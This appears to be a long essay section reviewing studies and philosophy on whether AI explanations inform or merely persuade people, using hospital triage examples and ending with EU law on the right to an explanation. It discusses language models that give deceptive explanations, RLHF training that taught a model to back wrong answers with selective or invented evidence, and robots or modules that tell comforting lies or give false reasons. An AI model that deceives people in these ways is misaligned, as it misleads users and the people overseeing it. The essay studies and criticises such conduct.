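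This supports de Graaf and Malle's point that people will attribute motives to a machine if it doesn't state any. The best remedy may be for the machine to give a rather unflattering reason. Lebrun and colleagues describe earlier research in which people distrusted a very cheap flight until they learned that the seats were uncomfortable. A machine could give such reasons without pretending to be a person. It would be odd for a robot to say "The car park pays me to fill empty spaces", but that would at least explain the ten dollars.

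Studies of chatbots also suggest that trust doesn't depend on seeming human. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) analysed more than 2,000 conversations between 115 people and language models. People trusted a model more if it seemed warm or competent, though only warmth made it seem more human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that a more humanlike design made people see an AI as more human without significantly raising their trust in it. Neither study tested explanations of decisions, but both suggest that a human manner doesn't raise trust by itself.

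### Liking an explanation and acting on it

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 16 hospital staff. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who drew up shift plans as part of their job. A prototype suggested changes to a plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Each participant considered six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

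Participants spoke well of the explanations, and several said that these made them more willing to act on the advice. Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants spent 24 per cent of their viewing time on the advice area when it included explanations and 19 per cent when it didn't. With explanations, they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the plan itself. Yet they accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their trust scores didn't change significantly either.

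Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reassured people, who read the reason instead of checking the plan. If so, the reassurance didn't increase acceptance. A simpler possibility is that ward managers can see for themselves whether a shift is overstaffed. The study had only 16 participants, three of whom never noticed the explanations, so it could have missed a modest effect. The reasons were also too brief to be a serious test of human-style explanation, although a busy colleague might well say no more.

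The same study shows why correlations between explainability and trust need careful interpretation. People who rated the prototype as more explainable also trusted it much more (a correlation of 0.71), but adding explanations to the advice did not significantly change either rating. The correlation may arise because people who like a system rate it highly on everything.

In the broadest summary of the evidence, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly of systems that don't generate text. They found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which they call moderate in their abstract and weak in their results. Weak is fairer, because a correlation of that size means differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the differences in trust.

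The results also varied much more between studies than chance would produce, so the average may not describe any particular system. About 25 of the studies presented explanations as narratives, but Atf and Lewis pooled these with charts and dashboards, so their figure can't show whether narratives do better. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and the nurse-scheduling results suggest that even a real rise in those scores might not change what people accept.

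### When it helps to sound like a person

The most useful habit for triage software to copy from a nurse is mentioning only what put one patient ahead of another. Winikoff's results suggest that people would trust the software a little more if it did this. They may also judge its competence more fairly if they recognize the reason as medical, provided that the software really used it.

An AI system that copies only a nurse's way of talking will probably do little to raise trust. "I was worried about his blood pressure" tells a listener no more about a man's condition than "his blood pressure was dangerously low." The wording may matter even less to a nurse who can read the monitor herself. This is partly a guess, because the experiments on wording compared sentences with charts and rules, and didn't compare how people and machines talk. A hospital could test it by giving some patients the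 first sentence, some the second, and others a reason with no information in it, then recording how many in each group asked to see somebody else.

A human manner is likely to backfire when it implies experiences the software hasn't had. "I've seen a lot of men his age with chest pain" is reassuring from a nurse, and nearly true of a program that learned from thousands of old records. "My father had the same thing" would be received about as badly as the robot's claim to have had lunch with friends. Some patients will take "I was worried about him" as a figure of speech, and others will wonder what else the software is making up.

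## Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones

People who accept more of an AI system's advice may also accept more of its mistakes. To test whether explanations inform people or merely persuade them, researchers show some people only the answers and others the answers with explanations, then measure how often each group accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Explanations that inform people should widen the gap between these two rates, while explanations that merely persuade will raise both by about the same amount.

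We can only test whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones if we know which answers are right. The test therefore works for triage, but Sophie's choices have no known right answer, so there it can only be applied to the facts a machine relies on.

### Eight exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) applied this test to the kinds of explanation that language models give. Each participant had finished high school and received eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

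The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might not.

The paper reports recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, which is the share of all judgements that were correct. These are enough to work out how many wrong answers people accepted. If $r$ is the share of right answers accepted, $w$ the share of wrong answers accepted and $A$ the accuracy, and half the answers are right, then

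$$A = \frac{r + (1 - w)}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad w = 1 + r - 2A$$

For the reasoning trace, recall was 76.0 per cent and accuracy was 60.4 per cent, so people accepted about 55 per cent of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives 53 per cent for the answer alone, 58 per cent for the one-sided explanation and 47 per cent for the two-sided one. The table uses the acceptance rates printed in the paper, which differ from these calculated rates by less than two percentage points.

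| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

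Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures don't support such a strong claim. People who read the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, as we would expect if the trace were informative. The one-sided explanation looks more like persuasion because it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right answers considerably more.

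The last column shows the paper's measure of "false trust", which was highest for people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that these people knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is probably true but implies that the explanations helped the others to do so. The paper's figures show that both the summary and the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone, although the paper describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that did.

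Each rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The paper's significance tests compare every other group with the two-sided one. People who read two-sided explanations judged more accurately than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than those who read one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). Palod and colleagues did not test the trace or the one-sided explanation against the answer alone, although their main conclusion depends on that comparison. Accuracy was almost the same for the trace and the two-sided explanation, so it seems unlikely that only one of them helped. Even the benefit of the two-sided explanation is uncertain, because in a simpler comparison in the same paper, its accuracy advantage over the answer alone could be anywhere from −2.6 to 17.0 points.

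The advantage of two-sided over one-sided explanations also depends on how often the AI is wrong, because reasons against an answer make people reject some right answers as well as wrong ones. If the rates in the table stayed the same, one-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements whenever the AI was right more than about 64 per cent of the time. With an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, people would judge 72 per cent of its answers correctly after one-sided explanations and 67 per cent after two-sided ones. The rates would probably change, though, because people would learn to accept more answers from a better AI. A hospital might still prefer two-sided explanations, accepting some needless doubt to catch a dangerous error, but it couldn't assume that they would increase the number of correct decisions.

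Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations and 56.5 per cent of the traces, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would have chosen the one-sided explanations. Researchers dispute how faithfully traces report a model's reasoning, but the one-sided explanations could have matched R1's reasoning only by luck, because a different model wrote them from just the problem and R1's answer.

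### Sources and contradictions

The concern that explanations merely increase agreement predates today's chatbots. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations whether or not the AI was right. The study used earlier kinds of AI, whose explanations were not long, fluent prose.

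Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the explanations that chatbots give by default, which give reasons for an answer but don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. An imaginary AI answered half of the questions correctly. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

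| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only an answer, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both. The increase was larger for right answers, but acceptance of wrong answers was already so high that it had less room to rise. Sources were more useful because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points and of right answers by 6.5, so it seems to have persuaded people without doing much to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

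Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. But 45 wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it, so the benefit may have come mainly from a minority who checked. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which chatbot users can't always count on.

Explanations made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without sources, people were likely to ask one 65 per cent of the time if they had seen no explanation, but only 28 per cent if they had. Ylikoski described this danger, in which people feel they understand too early and stop searching.

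Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues had not added the contradictions on purpose, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. But several participants wrote that they had noticed the contradictions and rejected the answers because of them.

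Explanations help people judge answers if explanations for right answers tend to look better than explanations for wrong ones. A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a reader can spot without knowing the subject. If a module designed to produce compelling explanations removed contradictions from its text without changing the answer, its explanations would be more convincing but less useful for judging whether the answer is right.

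### Explanations that argue for something false

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system designed to sometimes argue for falsehoods. They showed 589 people 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. People rated how true each headline seemed, received a verdict from the AI and could then revise their rating. Some people saw only the verdict, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

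Wrong verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. One possible reason is that deceptive explanations can be more interesting. For a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza", the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh, while the honest one was limited to the fact that the organization had announced no such event. Another possible reason is that honest explanations had less room to change people's beliefs, since someone who already thinks a headline is probably false can't move much further when the AI agrees.

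An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also included trivia, and one of its printed examples has the labels reversed. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange. The error may be only in the printed example, but if the experiment used the same labels, anyone "deceived" by that explanation had learned something true. The 2025 version's results come only from the headlines.

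People found the deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons didn't logically support the verdict. This fits the finding by Landes and colleagues that readers mostly check for serious flaws in an AI's reasons. Checking the logic offers limited protection, since a valid argument can start from a false claim. A tendency to think carefully or a low opinion of AI didn't necessarily protect people either.

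Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, considered an attacker who can't change an AI's answers but can change how it explains them. They gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. After each question, participants rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7 and indicated what they had based the rating on. In the roughly 65 per cent of cases where they said they had relied on the explanation, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

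Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a persuasive explanation can't detect a wrong answer. The way they divided the results exaggerates this somewhat. People who knew enough to spot a mistake would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge, so those who said they relied on the explanation would mostly be people who couldn't have spotted it. Everyone also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations created. It does show that these readers found explanations of right answers hardly more convincing than explanations of wrong ones, so an explanation's persuasiveness gave them almost no help in judging whether the answer was right.

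A patient is nearly always in this position, with only the explanation to go on.

### Training on approval

A language model can learn to write convincing explanations of wrong answers even if nobody intends deception. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This would reward correct answers if people always recognized mistakes, but they miss some, especially when they are short of time or the subject is hard. A wrong answer that looks right then scores as highly as a right one, and it may be easier to produce.

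In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story. The training increased how often people approved of the model's answers but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. The model learned to back its answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar experiment with computer programs, training raised acceptance of wrong programs by 18.3 percentage points.

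In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model being trained was given stories cut so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter as its answer about 98 per cent of the time.

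They then repeated one of the three experiments with complete stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward while getting worse at the task. They didn't repeat the part in which people judged the answers. They don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment provides little evidence of how often it happens when developers train models properly.

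The faulty version may still be a good guide to one bad way of training an explanation module. Suppose a hospital trained its triage software on patients' ratings of the explanations it gave them. The patients would be much like the reward models that had never read the story. They would see the decision and the argument for it, but not the medical facts needed to check either, so the software could improve its ratings only by sounding better to them. If experienced nurses rated the same explanations with the patients' charts in front of them, accurate explanations would be much more likely to get the highest ratings.

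Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2025 that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more inclined to agree with the user (cited in Palod et al.). A hospital that trained its software to sound like a caring nurse would therefore need to check that the software's answers hadn't become worse.

### When checking is easy

Explanations have worked better when they help people check an answer themselves. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easy enough to be worth the effort. The sources in Kim's experiment fit this idea, at least for the people who opened them.

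In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked a shift of workers at a Siemens factory to inspect pictures of electronic products for faults such as missing components. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI's score for how likely the inspected product was to be sound. In one of the two conditions, they also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the AI had located a possible fault. In a separate experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap.

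| Task | Right predictions accepted: score only | With heatmap | Wrong predictions accepted: score only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection | 93.5% | 98.6% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 72.4% | 82.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

In the factory, workers with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's right predictions and far fewer of its wrong ones, without taking any longer. Nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI would have done on its own. The radiologists also made better decisions overall with heatmaps, but they accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones. The heatmaps seem to have worked partly by persuading them to agree with the AI, which improved their decisions because the AI was usually right.

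The difference probably arises because factory workers can check a highlighted spot more easily than radiologists can. A factory worker can compare it with the picture of a faultless product and see whether a part is missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow on a lung still has to decide what it is, and the highlighting may make it look more suspicious. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

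A heatmap resembles a person pointing at something and saying "look there", although it isn't a human-style explanation. A sentence can also show people where to look. A nurse told "His blood pressure is 85 over 50" can check the monitor in a few seconds, while "I was worried about him" gives her nothing specific to check. At Southside, though, the number could be accurate without being the reason for the decision.

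### Evidence without a recommendation

The two-sided explanations in Palod's experiment still came with an answer, and the case against it was often weak. For one integral that the AI had solved correctly, the reasons for doubt included a possible misuse of the symmetry rule or a mistake in integrating by parts, and similar doubts could be raised about almost any calculation. Such warnings may help mostly by making people more cautious in general, which would explain why readers of the two-sided version also rejected more right answers than readers of the one-sided version did.

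In *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*, Miller (2023) proposes that AI advisers should not give recommendations. He imagines two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most AI advisers resemble Bluster, even those that explain why they rejected the other options, because all their evidence supports their own choice. Miller wants them to behave more like Prudence, an approach he calls "evaluative AI".

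For example, a nurse might suspect that the man with chest pain is having a heart attack. The software would list his low blood pressure and age as evidence for this, and the increase in pain when she presses on his ribs as evidence against it. If she then asked about a strained muscle, it would list the evidence for and against that too. Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka's blackboard was also meant to present arguments for both sides and leave the choice to the user, but Miller's proposal starts from the user's own ideas.

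Miller argues that this suits the way experts think. They use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options, and good experts then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on a single option. Without a recommendation, they also have nothing to accept blindly, though they could still rely too much on the evidence the software selects.

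Miller's paper is a position paper, and Palod's experiment doesn't test his proposal because everyone in it saw the AI's answer. The nearest evidence Miller discusses comes from Buçinca and colleagues, who studied ways to make people think before following an AI, such as having them decide before they see its recommendation. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly by helping people disregard wrong recommendations, but didn't significantly improve overall performance. Participants also liked them least. When Miller described his two friends to an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred Bluster, but people who prefer Prudence in a talk may well still choose Bluster when they have work to do.

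Miller recommends the approach for fairly high-stakes decisions that are rare enough for people to have time to explore the options. It would suit a doctor with a puzzling case better than a triage nurse with 30 people waiting. It offers even less to the woman with the cut arm, who isn't choosing between hypotheses. She could still benefit if the software gave the nurse evidence on both sides, because that would make the nurse more likely to notice when the woman should have gone first.

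## Whether it is right to give people the explanation that convinces them

A hospital might know that its software's explanations don't reflect how the software decides, but keep them because patients who hear them are calmer and complain less. Freiesleben and König would object, since they think machines should meet a higher standard than people, but they do little to defend that standard. Other philosophers have argued for and against it in detail.

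### The case for a single standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics demand too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without knowing it. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then search for a precedent. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was believable, although nobody can inspect how the judge formed it. Zerilli and colleagues think we are right to let people explain such decisions in a few sentences, as we do now.

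They argue that people usually want an explanation for a practical purpose, such as finding out whether a decision was justified. In their example, Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A complete record of her brain activity would be much less useful than that explanation. They conclude that machines should also explain decisions by giving reasons rather than describing their internal machinery.

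In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords suggested delaying some uses of neural networks until the networks could explain themselves fully. Zerilli and colleagues object that this could keep the technology out of the fields that would gain most from it, while people who couldn't meet the same requirement went on making the decisions. They would set the standard for explanations by how much is at stake, whether a person or a machine is deciding. But they think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

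Dorobantu and Wilks also think people are about as opaque as learned models. Thomson, van Stein and colleagues suggest in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* that opacity may be intrinsic to intelligent decision-making, and ask whether we need explanations to trust complex systems.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. Morris's participants could report quite accurately what had mattered to them when they chose between homes. Zerilli and colleagues also cite Langer's photocopier study to show that a justification can sway a group whatever its quality, but that study is weak evidence. Still, their argument assumes only that we accept many human reasons we can't verify, as we plainly do, not that people are hopeless at explaining themselves.

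### A false reason that harms nobody

Southside's software makes dangerous mistakes, and anyone can object to an explanation that hides them, so Southside is not a fair test of this argument. Suppose instead that a third hospital, Westside, has software that ranks patients just as well as a panel of senior doctors would. The software uses a pattern across hundreds of measurements, and nobody can put that pattern into words. A separate module finds the patient's most alarming reading and presents it as the reason for the patient's rank.

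The woman with the cut arm hears that the man went first because his blood pressure was low. It was low, but the software would have sent him in first even if it had been normal, so the explanation is false. It still convinces her, and it does no harm, because the order was right and no later patient suffers.

A single standard seems to permit this, since nobody would discipline a nurse who sent the man in on a hunch and then pointed to his blood pressure. But the explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend would rule it out. In one example they borrow from research on car insurance, a driver is told that he would have qualified for the cheapest price if no more than 10 per cent of his driving had been at night. At Westside, changing the man's blood pressure to normal would make no difference, so an explanation of this kind couldn't mention it.

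Zerilli and colleagues therefore defend short explanations in familiar terms, but not invented ones. Anyone who uses their argument to excuse Westside's module has to rely on the comparison with the nurse.

Some philosophers reply that the comparison fails because giving a reason commits a person to acting on it later. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to treat the next inexperienced applicant the same way, and will criticize her if she doesn't. She therefore has an incentive to act on the reason in future, even if it played no part in the first decision. Philosophers call this "mindshaping".

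Research on choice blindness gives it some support. In a follow-up to Johansson's photograph experiment, people who chose again between the same faces tended to pick the one they had defended, not the one they originally preferred. Strandberg and colleagues tricked people into defending the opposite of their own opinion on a policy. The change in opinion lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

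These experiments suggest that giving a reason can affect what someone does next, though they are odd support for human reasons, since people kept opinions that an experimenter had secretly given them. The argument is weaker when it claims that people's reasons must be fairly reliable because others don't often accuse them of inconsistency. Other people rarely have the evidence to do so. For years, a nurse could keep badly dressed patients waiting longer without anyone comparing the times.

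Westside's module has no influence on the software that orders the queue. If another man with equally low blood pressure comes in tomorrow, the software may make him wait, and the module will generate a reason for that too. The woman may take "because his blood pressure was low" as a guide to what the hospital will do next time, as she reasonably could if a nurse had said it. So the false reason misleads her, even though it does her no harm.

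In this case, though, patients are better off because the module has no influence. The software already orders them as well as senior doctors would, and making it follow a single reading would make it worse. Commitment makes people more predictable, but a nurse who feels bound by a reason she made up may likewise make worse decisions.

Newer systems might also narrow the difference. The argument about commitment concerned a separate program that explains a model's output without affecting it. If a language model reads its earlier explanations before making a new decision, those explanations could influence it, and a hospital could test whether it keeps to them.

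### Responsibility for the design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue for a double standard. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to an automatic control system, which pushed the plane's nose down. Described in human terms, the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. That summary is reasonable, but it leaves out the fact an engineer most needs to know, that the design let one broken sensor bring down an aircraft.

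Zerilli and colleagues could answer that a passenger and an engineer need different explanations. That seems right, and it suggests that much of this dispute is about who the explanation is for. The woman in the waiting room doesn't need a technical account of how the system works, but somebody at the hospital should be able to get one.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some models have no reasons that we could express in human terms. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs that recognizes dogs partly by calculating

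$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

where each $x$ is the colour of one pixel. We can't say what belief about dogs this represents. Another program might describe it approximately, but we couldn't check whether the description was faithful. They call such a model a "proper black box" and say that we have to explain it by its design instead.

Westside's software may well be a black box, in which case any simple medical reason for its decisions would be doubtful. Describing its design wouldn't help much either, because engineers could print every weight in the model and still not know why the man went first. The honest answer for the woman might be that the software relies on a combination of signs that doctors can't summarize, and that it has ordered past patients as well as senior doctors would have. This explains little, but it gives her some grounds for accepting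 the decision.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue more convincingly that we are more responsible for what an algorithm does because we can choose how to design it, whereas we have much less control over how a brain works. The same applies to the algorithm's explanations. The nurse who acts on a hunch and mentions blood pressure believes what she says and can't look inside her own head to check. Someone at Westside chose a module that names the most alarming reading whether or not that reading mattered, and could have chosen a different one.

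This answers the comparison with the nurse without a double standard. We forgive people for giving false reasons largely because they believe them. If the nurse knew that blood pressure had nothing to do with her decision and cited it to keep the woman quiet, she would be lying, and most people would think less of her even if nobody came to harm. A hospital that knows how its module works is in the same position as a nurse who knows her stated reason is false.

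It is also unclear how Westside knows that its false reasons are harmless. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that machines and people are equally transparent, but argues that the hidden part of human decision-making is safer because it is stable and similar from person to person. AI systems vary far more, and their hidden processes may lead to decisions that no person would make. Hill's extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. A more ordinary one is software that invents new ways to discriminate by race and to hide it.

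Hill is generous to people, whose unexamined judgements have done plenty of damage. But we have long experience of how those judgements go wrong. A hospital manager knows to look out for nurses who are tired or prejudiced, but probably wouldn't check whether a nurse was sorting patients by registration desk. Hill points out that plausible reasons can hide an alarming process. The example simply assumes that Westside's reasons are harmless. A real hospital would have to check whether they were, and a module that always produces a sensible reason would make that harder.

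A faithful explanation may not make a decision acceptable either. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that people who make decisions about others owe them proper consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. If Southside honestly told a man with chest pain that he had waited because he registered at desk 1, he would know how the hospital had wronged him, but the explanation would not undo the wrong.

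### Tact, nudges and lies

Indurkhya has considered whether machines may mislead people for their own good. Indurkhya (2023), in *Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots*, imagines three robots that look after someone:

- Casper helps Jane learn to walk again after a skiing accident. On a bad day she says that she will never walk normally.
- Gabby keeps Jack, an anxious driver, company in his car. He asks what another driver's gesture meant, and it was obscene.
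- Carla cares for Karen, who is in her nineties. Karen asks whether her cancer test results have come, and Carla knows that she doesn't have long to live.

He then discusses five approaches. For three of them he gives examples of what each robot could say:

| Approach | Casper to Jane | Gabby to Jack | Carla to Karen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | You are 10% slower than yesterday | He gave you the finger | You have three months to live |
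| Outright deception | You are 5% faster than yesterday | He was waving hello | You seem to be fine |
| Tactful deception | Your posture is 5% better | He was pointing to his sunroof | I'll check later; would you like some tea? |

The fourth approach is nudging, or designing a situation so that people behave in a certain way. A government that wants more organ donors can make donation the default, so that people have to tick a box to refuse. A robot could nudge someone to take her medicine. The fifth is self-deception, in which a person knowingly treats a machine as if it had feelings. People did this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple chatbot. Self-deception can be comforting, but Indurkhya warns that it can also become addictive.

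He thinks tact is perhaps the most effective approach for Casper and Carla, because it can spare people's feelings with less risk to their trust than an outright lie. It is also the hardest to build, since the robot has to know the person and find something suitable to say. He would generally avoid outright deception, though he thinks it may be justified when someone is dying or when the truth would hurt and not knowing it would do no harm. He doesn't think one rule can suit every culture, and wants robots to be able to use all five approaches as the situation requires.

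Indurkhya's examples of tact differ in how honest they are. Casper's remark is true if Jane's posture really has improved, and Indurkhya says that Casper must be able to assess this. Gabby's story about the sunroof is a lie. Carla offers to check later, which lets Karen believe there is no news. A defence of tact that justifies Casper's remark doesn't necessarily justify the other two.

His examples of honesty are also needlessly blunt. Few kind people would answer Karen's question by announcing how many months she has left, but they wouldn't have to deceive her either. When Indurkhya gave ChatGPT the same three situations, its reply for Carla told Karen that the cancer had advanced considerably, said how sorry it was and offered support. That is both truthful and gentle, and it doesn't fit any of his five approaches very well. If machines can manage it, there is less need for deception than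 his list suggests. (For Gabby, ChatGPT suggested pretending not to have caught the gesture.)

His warning about nudging bears most directly on explanations. He writes that nudging is essentially a kind of manipulation, however well intended, and that manipulation erodes trust. People who sense a nudge may resist it even when resisting harms them. He cites research in which readers felt more trust and control when a website's privacy statement kept their data private by default than when they had to tick a box to protect it. Nudges can also be abused. If Carla encourages Karen to see a doctor and several clinics are equally good, Carla's makers have a reason to favour one of them.

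### Would the explanation module be a nudge?

The 2023 paper doesn't consider whether the explanation module that Indurkhya proposed in 2019 would itself be a nudge.

There is a good case that it would. Its designers would study what persuades people and use what they learn to get people to accept decisions they might otherwise resist. The module would also invite the same kind of abuse as Carla's recommendations, because an understaffed hospital gains when patients stop asking why they are waiting.

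A defender could answer that a reason works differently from a default, because people can overlook a box they were supposed to tick but can question, check or reject a reason they hear. And if a doctor has two true reasons for an operation and gives a frightened patient the one he will understand, we would normally call that considerate, not manipulative. On this view, the module would only do systematically what thoughtful people already do.

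This is a fair defence of a module that gives faithful reasons, but not of one that gives false reasons. "Nudge" is too mild a word for giving people false reasons. A form that makes organ donation the default is a nudge, but everything on it can be accurate. Westside's statement about blood pressure is inaccurate, like Casper telling Jane that she is faster when she isn't. Such lies would probably work, since Danry's participants believed falsehoods more readily when an AI explained them. But Indurkhya himself thinks outright deception should usually be avoided.

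His exceptions don't fit triage very well either. A lie to Karen might at least spare her some misery, but a false reason for the order of a queue mainly helps the hospital avoid an argument, and it takes away the patient's chance to object.

Even a module that used only true reasons could manipulate people by choosing which ones to mention. Suppose the software moved a patient up partly because his blood pressure was low and partly because he had private insurance. A module that picked the more persuasive reason would mention only the blood pressure. Choosing reasons by how well they persuade tends to remove the ones people would object to, which are often the ones they most need to hear.

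A hospital could ask whether its explanations would still work if patients knew how the module chose them. The woman would have no reason to trust the module less if she learned that it mentioned blood pressure because that was what put the man ahead of her. But if she learned that it chose blood pressure because patients who hear that usually stop asking, she would probably feel manipulated, and her trust would then suffer just as Indurkhya predicts for nudges.

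### What European law requires

Some people in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation, and the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) makes it fairly clear that the explanation has to be true. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

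Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. It also gave her a score, but that score indicated very good credit. The Austrian court hearing the case observed that the right would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information, and asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

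The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so providing a complex mathematical formula is not enough. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it.

The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both intelligible and faithful to the procedure that was actually applied. Westside's module would fail the second requirement, however convincing its explanations were and even though its decisions were right. The ruling allows human-style explanations as long as they are accurate, but it may not settle how much a short explanation can omit.

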